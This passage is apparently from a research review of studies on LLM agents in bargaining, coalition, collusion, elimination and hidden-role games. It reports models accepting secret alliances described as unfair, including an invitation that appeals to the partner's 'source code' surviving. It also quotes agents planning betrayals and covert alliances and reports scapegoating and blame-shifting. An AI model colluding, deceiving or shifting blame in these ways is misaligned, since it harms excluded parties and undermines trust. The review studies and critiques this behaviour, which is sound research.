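*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) gives clearer evidence of agents choosing to exclude others. GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each seeking the best payoff for its own group. One proposed the final plan, all three voted on it, and every group received a fallback payoff if it failed. In 12 games with conflicting interests, the options always included one plan that benefited all three groups. Each game was run with two message formats under both majority and unanimity rules, giving 24 final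 offers per rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and every one left a group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone.

The veto protected the group that the other two might have excluded, but usually by preventing any deal. In a later game, Qwen3-Next-80B's proposer could have offered payoffs of 57, 47 and 50, with its own group's listed first. It offered 77, 33 and 71 instead. The second group voted no, and the three groups received the fallback payoffs of 41, 42 and 42. The offer would have been a profitable way to exclude the second group under majority rule. Because the deal needed unanimous approval, the proposer's group ended up with 16 points fewer than the compromise would have given it, so the offer looks more like a failure to anticipate the veto than a strategy of exclusion.

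Ali then showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60 games, even though the proposer's goal and the payoffs it saw did not change. This remedy is easy to apply, but its effect is modest. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a random choice would have put one of them to a vote in about half the games.

An agent can also harm its own side by accepting too little. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), agents negotiated repeatedly, and a deal needed four of five votes. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-Mini groups agreed in 99.5% of baseline games, but the rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its minimum, was 67.8%, compared with 14.7% with reasoning. In the main experiment, one party secretly wanted the talks to fail, and agents that kept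 trust scores identified it within a few games. The scores alone did not significantly improve agreement, but agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points when the prompt also explained how to use them.

More disclosure does not always help either. In a trading experiment, *Who Should Know What?* (2026) finds that replacing coarse information about others' preferences with full information raised GPT-6 Luna's gains from 68.9% to 79.0% of the maximum but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7% to 90.8%.

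### Stable groups

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied which groups agents want to belong to. Six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B, repeatedly chose whether to stay in their group, join another or work alone on a question. An arrangement is Nash-stable if no agent would prefer to change its choice while the others keep theirs. With an ordinary prompt, 41.8% of 400 runs ended in a stable arrangement. A prompt that led agents through the skills, value and coordination costs of each group raised this to 73.2%, mainly by making their choices more consistent.

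Whether an arrangement is stable doesn't tell us whether it excludes anyone. If all six agents work together and none wants to leave, the arrangement is stable and nobody is left out. If five agents shut out a sixth that wants to join, the arrangement is unstable by this definition, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the five would accept the sixth. Similarly, in the majority game with 90 points, two players can exclude the third even though no division is stable.

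The formula for a group's value takes the group's best score on each of three skills, averages them, subtracts 0.15 times the group's size to the power of 1.3, and divides the result equally among the members. The first GPT-4 agent is worth 0.57 alone but gets at most 0.19 in a pair, and the other agents also do best alone. If the agents followed the formula exactly, the only stable arrangement would therefore be for all six to work alone. Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking the agents about their preferences, so the 73.2% measures whether agents said they were content with their groups, not whether they had formed profitable alliances or shut anyone out.

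## Offers of a secret alliance

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a secret alliance against the other players, described it as unfair, and let them refuse. This setup falls between the case of the saboteur, which was following orders when it isolated another party in a negotiation, and that of the sellers, which fixed prices with only a profit goal and a way to send messages. Ten of the twelve models accepted the alliance at least 98% of the time.

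### Liar's Bar and Cleanup

Liar's Bar is a bluffing game for up to four players. The deck has eight queens, eight kings, eight aces and four jokers, which can stand for any card. Each player gets five cards, and the program picks queen, king or ace as the target for the round. A player lays down one to three hidden cards and claims that they are all targets. The next player can accept the claim or challenge it. If the claim was false, the player who made it loses the challenge, and if it was true, the challenger loses.

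The loser takes a shot from an imaginary six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet. The chamber advances each time, so a player's first shot is fatal with probability 1/6 and a sixth would certainly be fatal. A player earns 2 points for exposing a bluff, correctly leaving an honest play unchallenged, or emptying their hand without a challenge. The last survivor gets 3 points, and each eliminated player loses 2. The player with the most points overall wins, so each agent has both an individual reward and a relative one.

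Cleanup is a mixed-motive game on a grid of 30 squares with a river down the middle. An agent earns a point by stepping on an apple. Pollution builds up in the river, and new apples stop appearing once it reaches 6 units. Cleaning a square removes up to 5 units but earns nothing, so each agent is better off if another does it. An agent can also "zap" a neighbour, freezing it for five steps. The prompt recommended zapping as a way to gain a competitive edge, so the attacks in this game were not spontaneous.

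### From offer to alliance

Zeng and Rudzicz offered two tools. One was a private message channel between two players, and the other gave both players the same secret strategic hints. An alliance formed in four steps:

1. The program described the tool to one agent and asked it to accept or refuse.
2. An agent that accepted named one of the other players as its partner.
3. The program invited that player to join.
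4. If the partner also accepted, the tool became active.

The baseline offer described the tool as something from the game's designer that would help the pair score much higher than the other players or eliminate them. It also included the sentence "This tool is unfair to other players."

The invitation to the partner was pushier. The published version, for the hint tool, promised an "unbeatable advantage" and called the alliance a path to "ensuring your source code survives". It required the partner to protect the first agent's bluffs by never challenging its plays, and to help that agent eliminate the other players.

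Four small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each received 500 offers of each tool, and they accepted all 4,000 offers. Larger models received 100 offers of each tool. Mixtral-8x7B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 always accepted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted every channel and 98% of the hints. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. The results in Cleanup were almost identical.

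Such uniform numbers are less informative than they look. Asking a model the same question 500 times measures how consistently it answers that question, and a slightly different question may get a different answer. When Zeng and Rudzicz paraphrased the unfair hint offer for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it accepted 68% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Also, if a model accepts every offer in both games, comparing the games can't show whether fiercer competition makes an alliance more attractive.

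### What the wording changed

Zeng and Rudzicz rewrote the offer in five ways without changing what the tools did. Two models had refused the baseline offer, and the table shows how often they accepted each version.

| Wording of the offer | Claude, channel | Claude, hint | Qwen, channel | Qwen, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No mention of the designer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
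| No mention of the designer or of unfairness | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Neutral | 100% | 49% | 58% | 90% |
| Ethical concerns listed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ethical concerns and penalties listed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude still refused when the offer omitted the word "unfair" but mentioned fighting and eliminating the other players. The neutral version left out that language too, and described a private channel for exchanging information and coordinating with another player. Claude accepted that version every time.

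This version changed the tone and also removed the statement that the tool would hurt others. An agent could still have inferred the harm, since a channel that only two of four rivals can use is bound to put the others at a disadvantage. But private conversation is a normal part of many games, so accepting the neutral offer is weaker evidence of a willingness to harm others than accepting the baseline offer. Zeng and Rudzicz suggest that agents refuse once an offer contains enough obvious signs of harm. This matters outside games because somebody who wants agents to collude has no reason to label the tool as unfair.

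Listing ethical concerns had the opposite effect, and the larger models that had accepted the baseline offer now almost always refused. The small models responded less. Mistral-7B, for example, still accepted 81% of the time, and 42% when the offer also warned of penalties such as disqualification and the loss of all points. However, these versions did some of the agent's moral reasoning for it by telling it "you realised that using this tool raises ethical concerns".

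Objections had less effect once an agent had accepted. In another test, Zeng and Rudzicz offered the channel ten times within one conversation, adding a stronger objection each time. By the tenth offer, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate had fallen from 100% to 40%. Once it refused in a conversation, it refused every later offer. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 accepted all ten offers, even after reading that outsiders' scores fell by over 80% and that using the tool was equivalent to cheating. Having accepted once may have made them more likely to accept again.

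Claude refused every time, even when it was told in later offers that the other players were AI models, that the designer had intended the tool as part of the game, and finally that no one would be harmed and refusing would only lower its score. A belief that real players would suffer therefore can't fully explain its refusals, unless it disbelieved these assurances.

### Tools for everybody

A model may also accept a secret tool because it tends to accept any tool. To check this, Zeng and Rudzicz used neutral wording to offer the eight larger models two harmless tools, both open to all players on equal terms. One summarized the patterns of play so far, and the other gave general advice.

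Claude never accepted the summaries and accepted the advice 37% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B refused both. Since these models accepted the secret tools much more often under similar wording, Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that general compliance does not explain the results. That holds for Claude and Qwen, but the other six models accepted all four tools every time. Those six are also the larger models that had accepted the unfair offer, and the test does not rule out that they accept whatever the program offers.

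Under neutral wording, Claude always turned down a harmless tool that everybody could use and always accepted a secret one that only two players could use. A concern for fairness would predict the reverse. Perhaps the shared tool seemed to offer no advantage, or the word "private" deterred Claude less than its explanations for refusing the baseline offer suggest.

Zeng and Rudzicz compared Claude's explanations for 40 refusals with GPT-4.1's explanations for 40 acceptances. Claude called the tool unfair in 35 explanations and GPT-4.1 did so in 36. Claude always appealed to fairness or the integrity of the game, and in 11 cases added that it would rather lose than accept. GPT-4.1 always appealed to winning or survival. Zeng and Rudzicz infer that the models recognize the same harm but weigh it differently.

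The agreement that the tool was unfair reveals little, since the offer had just called it unfair. GPT-4.1's reasons similarly echo the rules of Liar's Bar, which gave each agent the goal of maximizing its survival and points. In the published examples, each model also gives its decision before its reasons, so the reasons may be justifications for a decision already made. Some explanations from both models mention that other players might get similar tools later. The published offer doesn't mention this, so the agents may have seen a different prompt when they explained themselves. If they expected everyone to get a turn with such a tool, accepting would have seemed less unfair.

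### Partners that refused

An agent that accepts an offer still needs a partner. Let p be the probability that it accepts, q the probability that it then names a particular player, and r the probability that this player agrees. The probability of an alliance with that player is p × q × r, and summing over all possible partners gives the overall probability of an alliance.

GPT-4.1 accepted every hint but named Claude as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only the remaining 3% of offers led to an alliance. The table gives the rates for the four models that Zeng and Rudzicz accessed through their developers' services.

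| First agent | Accepted channel | Channel alliance formed | Accepted hint | Hint alliance formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini did better because it nearly always chose GPT-4.1, which was willing to collude. Among the open-weight models, every accepted offer led to an alliance because they all chose partners that agreed. Judging by their answers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 were just as willing to collude, but they misjudged which models would join them. In one explanation, GPT-4.1 said it chose Claude because Claude was likely to be logical and strategic.

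One agent that refuses on principle can therefore block many alliances if it is also every other agent's preferred partner. But an agent that could try someone else after a refusal would soon find a willing partner in this group. The wording of the offer mattered here too. With neutral wording, the share of DeepSeek-R1's channel offers that led to an alliance rose from 23% to 100%. GPT-4.1's share rose only from 30% to 36%, partly because the invitations to partners did not always use the neutral wording.

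### What the allies did in play

To see what happened after an alliance formed, Zeng and Rudzicz ran full games with the four small models, repeating each condition three times. In Liar's Bar, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B became allies at game 20 of 50, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B remained outside. In Cleanup, Mistral-7B allied with Llama-3.1-8B through the channel from game 5 of 20, or with Qwen2.5-7B through the hints from game 10. The table shows average points per game for alliance members and outsiders.

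| Game and tool | Members before | Members after | Outsiders before | Outsiders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.3 | 31.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Liar's Bar, hint | 11.9 | 21.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Cleanup, hint | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |

Alliance members gained a great deal in Liar's Bar, and the outsiders' points hardly changed. In Cleanup, the members gained little or nothing, while the outsiders lost nearly everything.

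Zeng and Rudzicz summarize the gap with an equality index, which is 1 if all four players have the same total and 0.5 if two of them split everything equally. In Liar's Bar, the index was 0.74 without a tool, 0.69 with hints and 0.60 with the channel. In Cleanup, it was 0.94, 0.79 and 0.67. The index uses totals for the whole run, including the games before the alliance, so it understates how unequal the later games were.

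In Liar's Bar, the future members were already scoring over three times as much as the others before the alliance began. But the alliance probably caused the later jump, because in runs without a tool the same pair's average rose only from 8.4 points before game 20 to 8.7 afterwards.

With the channel, the largest change in the members' behaviour was a fall in their challenge rate from 98% to 31%. Their bluffing rose only from 44% to 51%. Before the alliance, a bluff in front of a future ally almost always led to a shot at the bluffer. Afterwards, an ally could leave the bluff unchallenged. The ally then gave up the 2 points for exposing it, but its partner stayed alive and came closer to emptying its hand.

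Sparing each other may not account for the whole fall. Only the next player can challenge, and in a published example the order was Llama-3.1, Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen. Mistral could therefore spare Llama-3, but Llama-3 could not spare Mistral until both outsiders had been eliminated. If Mistral never challenged and Llama-3 challenged as often as before, the pair's average rate would be roughly 49%. To reach 31%, the allies must have spent much of the game facing only each other or have challenged outsiders less often as well. Counting challenges against allies and outsiders separately would show whether they also challenged outsiders less.

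The points system may have amplified the gain. Players earn 2 points for leaving an honest play alone, and these two small models had previously challenged almost everything. An agreement that made them challenge less could have raised their scores without lowering the outsiders' scores, which stayed level. The alliance still hurt the outsiders' chances of winning, because the player with the most points wins.

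The allies also probably did not devise this strategy themselves. The hints told them never to challenge each other, to challenge outsiders more aggressively, and to share information about their cards. Members with the channel received no such hints, but 74% of their 1,869 messages contained promises not to challenge. They were probably repeating the terms of their invitation. The first term in the hint invitation was a commitment never to challenge the partner, and Zeng and Rudzicz describe the channel's invitation as having the same structure, although they write that no prompt requested the promises.

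Members revealed their cards in 80% of the messages. This looks more like their own idea, because the published channel template does not ask for it, though it does display the sender's hand just above the space for the message. In 74% of messages they named an opponent to target. Their planning was not always sound, and in one message the agent called Luke agreed to "take down Lily and Luke", which would have meant eliminating itself.

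### The zaps that could not miss

The outsiders' collapse in Cleanup appears to come from a change in the rules. In the first version of the paper, Zeng and Rudzicz say the secret tools guaranteed that every zap by an ally would hit an outsider. The two members of a channel alliance zapped in about 65% of their moves both before and after forming it, so together they made more than six zaps every five steps. Two well-aimed zaps in that time are enough to keep both outsiders permanently frozen, so the outsiders stopped cleaning and collecting apples.

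Zeng and Rudzicz then turned this feature off in a single run of 20 games for each tool. The outsiders' average score fell from 5.8 to 5.3 with the channel and stayed at 5.7 with the hints, and neither tool had a statistically significant effect. The revised version of the paper states that zaps hit only adjacent agents, with or without an alliance, but its equality figures for Cleanup are the same as in the first version. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the collapse is better evidence of the effect of guaranteed hits than of the effect of coordination between the agents.

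Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the allies still intended to collude without the guarantee, because they zapped much more often than the outsiders. But the gap was 42 percentage points before the channel alliance and 39 points after it, so the alliance did not create the gap. Mistral already used 87% of its moves to zap before it had an ally. The published examples are more suggestive of collusion. In one, an ally waits beside an apple for an outsider to approach and zaps the outsider before collecting the apple, and the allies never zap each other. Counting how often each agent zapped its ally before and after the alliance would show whether this was typical.

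### Accepting an alliance and seeking one

Zeng and Rudzicz ask whether models choose to collude, and the agents did have a real choice, since refusing was as easy as accepting and the competitive goal was the same either way. Their results show that many models will take an unfair advantage over rivals when someone describes it to them and asks for an answer. To seek an alliance, an agent would also have to think of the idea, approach a partner unprompted, and prefer this to its other available moves.

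The offer interrupted the game to draw attention to one tool, explained how to use it against the other agents, and listed the possible partners. Several versions described the tool as something the agent had noticed among other tools, but the program presented only this one and required a decision. An agent that accepted under those conditions might never have looked for such a tool on its own.

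It may also have regarded the tool as a legitimate part of the game, since Liar's Bar allows lying and the baseline offer came from the designer. Zeng and Rudzicz respond that the outsiders had not agreed to the alliance and could not detect it, which is a good reason to prefer refusal in a system that serves real people. They also argue that most models still accepted when the offer did not mention the designer. This is less persuasive, because a tool found in the game's own tool pool still looks like part of the game. GPT-4.1 gradually switched to refusing when the offers compared the tool to cheating, which suggests that its view of what the game permitted affected its choice.

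Other evidence suggests that agents sometimes take the initiative. *Shall We Team up* (Wu et al., 2024) reports that competing agents found opportunities to gain by cooperating without being explicitly prompted to. Sellers also proposed price floors over an ordinary message channel without an explicit prompt. Elimination games test this initiative more directly than offering an agent an alliance does, because agents can choose which allies to approach.

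In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did not offer the agents an alliance. The agents shared a cooperative goal, such as dividing tasks well. Two of them also had a secret channel in addition to the public one, but nobody told the pair to pursue a goal of its own. A language model judged the conversations, and a separate measure compared the outcome of the agents' actions with what full cooperation would have achieved. Nakamura and colleagues report that most of the nineteen models they tested showed a tendency to collude.

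Some of this may be ordinary teamwork. In one reported example of unprompted behaviour, an agent uses the secret channel to claim a task that suits its skills and proposes that the pair avoid duplicating work. Two agents that plan privately can also lower the group's result by accident, because the others lack information. The secret channel gave the pair extra communication as well as secrecy, and the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

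Nakamura and colleagues also found that agents often planned to collude and then chose actions that did not serve the plan, which they call "collusion on paper". Accepting an alliance may therefore not be a good measure of harm. Zeng and Rudzicz studied play only with four small models, so it is unknown whether GPT-4.1, which accepted offers of an alliance, would have used it skilfully, badly or not at all.

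A stronger test of whether agents seek secret alliances would list a private channel among a dozen ordinary tools and never mention it again. Experimenters could then record how many agents use the channel, whom they contact, and whether agents left out of it do worse than in games without the channel. Running the same games with a pooled reward would show whether competition makes agents more likely to look for an ally.

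## Games in which agents vote each other out

Zeng and Rudzicz used a program to propose an alliance to their agents and explain its advantages. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) left agents to find their own allies in a game inspired by the television contest *Survivor*. The rules force a removal every round, so the game cannot show whether agents would exclude anyone if they didn't have to. Testing that would require a vote in which agents could keep everyone and gained nothing from a removal. Elimination games can still show whom agents choose to exclude and how they organize the exclusion.

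### Five removals and a jury

Each game has seven agents, all running different models, which know each other only by labels such as QSZX. A round has four steps:

1. In random order, each agent picks another for a private conversation.
2. Each agent makes a pitch to the whole group for staying in the game.
3. Each agent votes privately to remove one of the others and writes down its reason. The agent with the most votes leaves, and the program breaks ties at random.
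4. All seven agents, including those already out, update their memories of the game.

After five rounds, two agents remain. They make their final pitches, and the five that have left choose the winner.

Betraying an ally can hurt an agent in this last vote. Suppose A and B have promised to protect each other and reach the last three with C. A can keep its promise and help B remove C, or it can join C and remove B. The removed agent becomes the fifth juror, and A needs three of the five votes to win. Unlike C, B would have a broken promise to hold against A. A might still prefer to betray B if B would be harder to beat in the final.

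In a funding proposal for *Agent Island*, Murphy likewise writes that aggressive play can help an agent survive but may alienate the jury, the players who decide the winner. Because ballots are private, the damage to an agent's chances of winning also depends on whether the jury learns who betrayed whom.

Only one agent can win, so each agent's reward depends on beating the others. The stakes are low, though, because the agents gain nothing outside the game by winning.

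### Results of 999 games

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and estimated a skill score for each. A model's chance of winning a game is its score divided by the sum of all seven players' scores. GPT-5.5 came first with 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex with 2.86. Against six opponents with a score of 1, GPT-5.5 would win about 48% of games (5.64/11.64). It actually won 68 of its 152 games (45%), compared with the 14% that an average player would win.

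These scores combine how well a model survives votes with how well it wins over a jury, so a high score doesn't mean that the model betrays its allies more often. In the proposal, Murphy also warns that the game could fail to separate what agents can do from what they tend to do. An agent might be able to manipulate others more than it does, or might behave differently because it recognizes a test.

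### Backing a finalist from the same company

Murphy then tested whether jurors favour models from their own provider, the company that developed them. The analysis covers about 1,800 votes between finalists from different providers and adjusts for the overall popularity of each provider's finalists. Jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from their own provider (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8).

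| Finalist's provider | Extra support from same-provider jurors (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +15.7 | 10.2 to 21.3 |
| Google | +10.4 | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | +7.5 | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| All others | +3.8 | −6.7 to 14.3 |
| Anthropic | +3.7 | −1.7 to 9.1 |

Murphy writes that Google, OpenAI and xAI finalists account for most of the effect, but only OpenAI's interval excludes zero, so the data on Google and xAI are compatible with no preference. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is more reliable because their intervals do not overlap.

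The labels hid each model's identity, so loyalty to a company's name is an unlikely explanation. Models from the same company may write alike and look for the same qualities in a pitch. This similarity could also have made them allies earlier in the game, in which case some jurors were rewarding an ally for past support.

Another possibility is that OpenAI's models were better judges of play. Jurors from other companies chose OpenAI finalists about 61% of the time. If stronger models are better at recognizing a strong player, OpenAI's jurors would choose these finalists even more often, even if they did not favour their own company's models. Adjusting for the finalist's provider does not rule this out, because it accounts only for how popular those finalists were with jurors in general. Checking whether each juror had made a pact with the finalist it chose would help separate these explanations.

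### One alliance from start to finish

Murphy leaves for later work the question of whether groups of collaborating models emerge, but publishes excerpts from one game that show an alliance. In the first round, XTFR and ZJLW agreed in private not to vote against each other and to vote together against whoever made the weakest pitch. PXBB made similar pacts with several players and later described them as "guardrails, not a bloc".

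By round 3, five players remained. PXBB and XTFR both warned the group about players who focused on who was allied with whom, and PXBB mentioned that the two had agreed on this criterion. QSZX pointed out that their wording was similar and called it "coordination pretending to be principle". XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW then voted QSZX out, and all three cited its accusation as a reason.

QSZX was at least partly right. XTFR and PXBB had coordinated, and ZJLW wrote that its vote also honoured its pact with XTFR. But QSZX had its own non-vote pacts with FDDZ and PXBB. FDDZ voted against ZJLW that round to protect QSZX, because it believed ZJLW's group had cast three votes against QSZX in round 2. ZJLW had told everyone that it voted against a different player in round 2.

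XTFR and PXBB voted against FDDZ in round 4, and PXBB again complained that suspicions of a bloc were unfounded. In round 5 they both voted against ZJLW. The three had gained from voting together while outsiders remained, but only two could reach the final. As in the majority game, any two of the last three players could do better by dropping the third.

The jury affected how the finalists presented this last betrayal. XTFR told the jurors that voting against ZJLW, despite their strong ties, proved that it put its rules before loyalty. PXBB, which claimed to have stayed independent throughout, won. A single game cannot show how common such alliances are, but the agents in this one clearly formed an exclusionary coalition without being told whom to ally with.

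### Betrayal in the Elimination Game

Lech Mazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark* (2025) uses similar rules with eight models. In each round, the players make short public statements, rank each other as partners for private talks, exchange up to three private messages and vote one player out. When two remain, the six eliminated players vote out one of them.

A leaderboard from March 2025 ranks 24 models by how long they lasted. GPT-4.5 Preview (6.68) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning (6.66) scored too close together to separate, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (6.32). Gemini 2.0 Flash came last (3.22). Newer models have since replaced all of these.

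Mazur also charts a "buddy betrayal rate", which measures how often a model betrays a partner from a private chat, and a matching rate for how often its partners betray it. A chat partner is not necessarily an ally, so voting against one may not break a promise. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told one player in private, "P1 and I have our alliance, but you're not part of it."

Some betrayals may also be unavoidable. If the measure includes partners from earlier rounds, an agent in the last three that has talked to both others must betray one of them. A better measure would count only votes against players the agent had promised to protect, and compare the result with random voting.

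Players' stated reasons for their votes suggest that they often targeted whoever looked threatening. In the first round, they removed Llama 3.3 70B mainly because its early efforts to form alliances looked dangerous. They removed Mistral Small 3 for similar reasons, but also because its messages seemed generic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote of its closest ally, "I need to break our alliance now as they're too strategically strong".

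These explanations could apply to almost any player, because everyone in the game has to build alliances. Mazur's summaries of the votes also describe different models in nearly the same terms: too strategic, too adaptable, too unpredictable. A model's explanation may imitate what a *Survivor* contestant would say as much as it reflects what decided the vote.

The summaries do support the idea that betrayal loses jury votes. Juries rejected Llama 3.3 70B because its play seemed self-serving and cutthroat, and Mistral Large 2 because it seemed to put short-term gains above trust. A finalist therefore benefits from removing its rivals without appearing to have schemed against them.

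Some agents planned for this from the start. One DeepSeek R1 player proposed to "keep P6 trusting until we pivot". *A Game of Bots*, a blog post about the game's logs, quotes a Claude 3.7 Sonnet player who planned to keep an alliance strong privately but "appear distant publicly". A Mistral player suggests removing two opponents because they seem strategic, and a DeepSeek R1 player picks the "loudest threat". A language model selected the post's examples when asked for the scariest messages in random samples, so they show what the agents could come up with rather than how they usually talked.

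### A pattern in the white space

In these games, agents need no evidence of wrongdoing to remove a player. Scapegoating also involves an accusation. The most striking example comes from the AI Village, a project in which agents with their own computers work together and share a group chat. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes 12 of these agents building a role-playing game together when some of them might be saboteurs.

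Every morning, each agent secretly rolled a die. An agent that rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day and tried to slip references to eggs into the game without the others noticing. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote to exclude a suspect until the next morning.

GPT-5 was not a saboteur, but on the first day it had technical problems and was unusually quiet, which made the other agents suspicious. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was certain that GPT-5 was a saboteur. It claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the pattern of white space in a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent went along with this, and the group voted unanimously to remove GPT-5, which apologized.

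The group mistook GPT-5's inability to communicate for a motive. It also had little reason to connect the two days, because the game rolled new roles each morning and GPT-5's silence on day 1 revealed nothing about its role on day 2. The blank messages were not adequate evidence of anything, so the accusation fits the definition of scapegoating well.

However, this is a single anecdote, and Tekofsky does not give the total number of votes or the share that removed innocent agents. The group also caught four real saboteurs, although some were easy to catch. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, announced its plan in the group chat. The agents hunted for saboteurs because they were instructed to as part of the game, and no comparison group worked on the same project without that instruction.

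Accusations may be persuasive even when the evidence is weak. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, studied this in Werewolf, where villagers try to identify the hidden wolves. They showed 1,224 game messages to 40 configurations of open-weight models and measured how each message changed an observing villager's beliefs. Larger models were better at using the game's history to tell wolves from villagers, but accusations still strongly influenced them. This could help explain why the AI Village followed DeepSeek-V3.2, though most of the agents there ran on models outside that study.

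### How often groups expel the innocent

Hidden-role games allow more systematic measurement because the program records who is guilty. In *The Traitors* (2025), Curvo put ten copies of one model into each game, three as traitors and seven as "faithful" players who did not know who the traitors were. Each night the traitors eliminated a faithful player. The next day the remaining players talked and voted somebody out, and the program revealed that player's role. The faithful won by removing all the traitors, and the traitors won once they equaled or outnumbered the faithful.

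Curvo reports how often faithful players voted for a traitor and how many players of each kind survived, but not how many expulsions were wrongful. The last column gives an estimate for each model, based on the survival rates. For example, GPT-4o groups lost an average of 4.2 faithful players and 0.2 traitors per game. One faithful player dies before every vote, so there must have been about 2.2 votes per game, of which 2.0 removed a faithful player.

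| Model | Faithful votes for a traitor | Traitors that survived | Expulsions that were wrongful (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56% | 33% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 33% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 93% | 90% |

On the first day, six of the nine remaining players are faithful, so expelling a player at random would remove a faithful one 67% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini expelled faithful players less often than that, but GPT-4o did so much more often. A faithful player voting at random that day would pick a traitor 37.5% of the time, nearly four times as often as GPT-4o's faithful players did.

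If GPT-4o's players had only lacked information, their results would have been close to chance, so something must have misled them. Curvo suggests that GPT-4o's traitors were more persuasive. The other players may also have been easier to mislead, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations because the same model played both sides. Each model played only ten games, and all three models are now old.

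These rates also don't measure a willingness to blame others without evidence. Every player had to vote for someone each day, and the prompt told traitors to deceive. A faithful player that believed a convincing lie may have had reasonable evidence for its mistaken vote.

In other games, the agents' voting errors look more like a lack of skill. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5-mini, in six hidden-role games. In most of these games, the smallest models did not reliably beat chance at voting for hidden opponents. *Who's the Impostor?* (Fu) reports 90,720 games in which one of four players, the impostor, has a different secret word from the others. The impostor won between 28% and 69% of games, depending on the model. If the impostor wins whenever the vote misses it, random voting would let it win about 75% of games, so voters did slightly better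 than chance even when the impostor won 69%.

An agent that withholds information out of caution may look guilty to other players. In 100 games of Werewolf in *WOLF* (2025), observers flagged werewolves as deceptive 60% of the time and villagers 48% to 50%. Villagers often admitted to hedging or leaving something out, and the others took this for deception. The amount of data is unclear because *WOLF* reports 324 statements in total, but an average of 32.4 per game would give 3,240.

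A skilled liar can make the problem worse. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 won 96.7% of its games in a Werewolf tournament run by the startup Foaster.ai and was notably good at deceiving villagers over several rounds. Its opponents' mistakes therefore reflect GPT-5's skill as much as their own readiness to blame.

### When agents can decline to accuse

Players in Among Us can skip a vote, so accusing someone is more of a choice. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games with Llama 3.2. Crewmates could win by finishing their tasks or by ejecting every impostor, and impostors could kill them. Crewmates won more often in games with more ejections, partly because ejecting the impostors is one way to win. The analysis counts ejections of innocent players and impostors together, so it does not show how often innocent players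 were ejected.

Milkowski and Weninger also classified deceptive statements. About 91% were vague or evasive, 2% were false and 0.7% concealed a relevant fact. The last figure probably understates how often players withheld information, because the classifier labelled only what they said.

In *LieCraft* (2026), Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues have five agents secretly choose, before each mission, whether to cooperate or to sabotage it for a possible bonus. After the mission, each cooperator can accuse one player, and an accusation succeeds only if a majority of cooperators agree on it. Averaged over ten scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%.

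Olson and colleagues score accusations by difficulty. With one saboteur among the other four players, a correct accusation earns 4 points, a false one loses 1.25, and naming nobody earns 0.5. Random accusations would then average about 0.06 points, while the 12 models averaged roughly 1.1 to 1.7 overall. If every mission had one saboteur and every cooperator accused somebody, an average of 1.4 would mean that about half of the accusations were false. But the number of saboteurs varied and players could decline to accuse, so we cannot work out from the scores how often these models blamed the innocent. Missions without saboteurs would be the most informative, because every accusation in them is false, but the published averages do not separate them from the rest.

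The saboteurs sometimes directed suspicion at others after someone accused them. Such blame-shifting made up all of the successful deceptive statements from both Gemma 3 models, half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, 17% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, 14% of GPT-4o's and none of Llama 3.3's. These are shares of successful deception, so a model that rarely sabotaged can have a high figure. Claude, for example, became a saboteur in 5% of its choices. Under the rules, every saboteur had a reason to shift blame, because it lost the bonus if correctly accused.

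### Blame after a shared failure

Most of these games have a culprit, so suspicion is reasonable even when it falls on the wrong player, but an ordinary failure may be nobody's fault. No published experiment appears to have tested groups of agents that fail together and can punish a member, with some groups competing for a reward and others sharing it. Experimenters could do this by secretly corrupting a file and letting the agents blame a colleague, an accident or nobody. If competing agents blamed colleagues more often than agents sharing a reward, that would be evidence that rivalry causes scapegoating.

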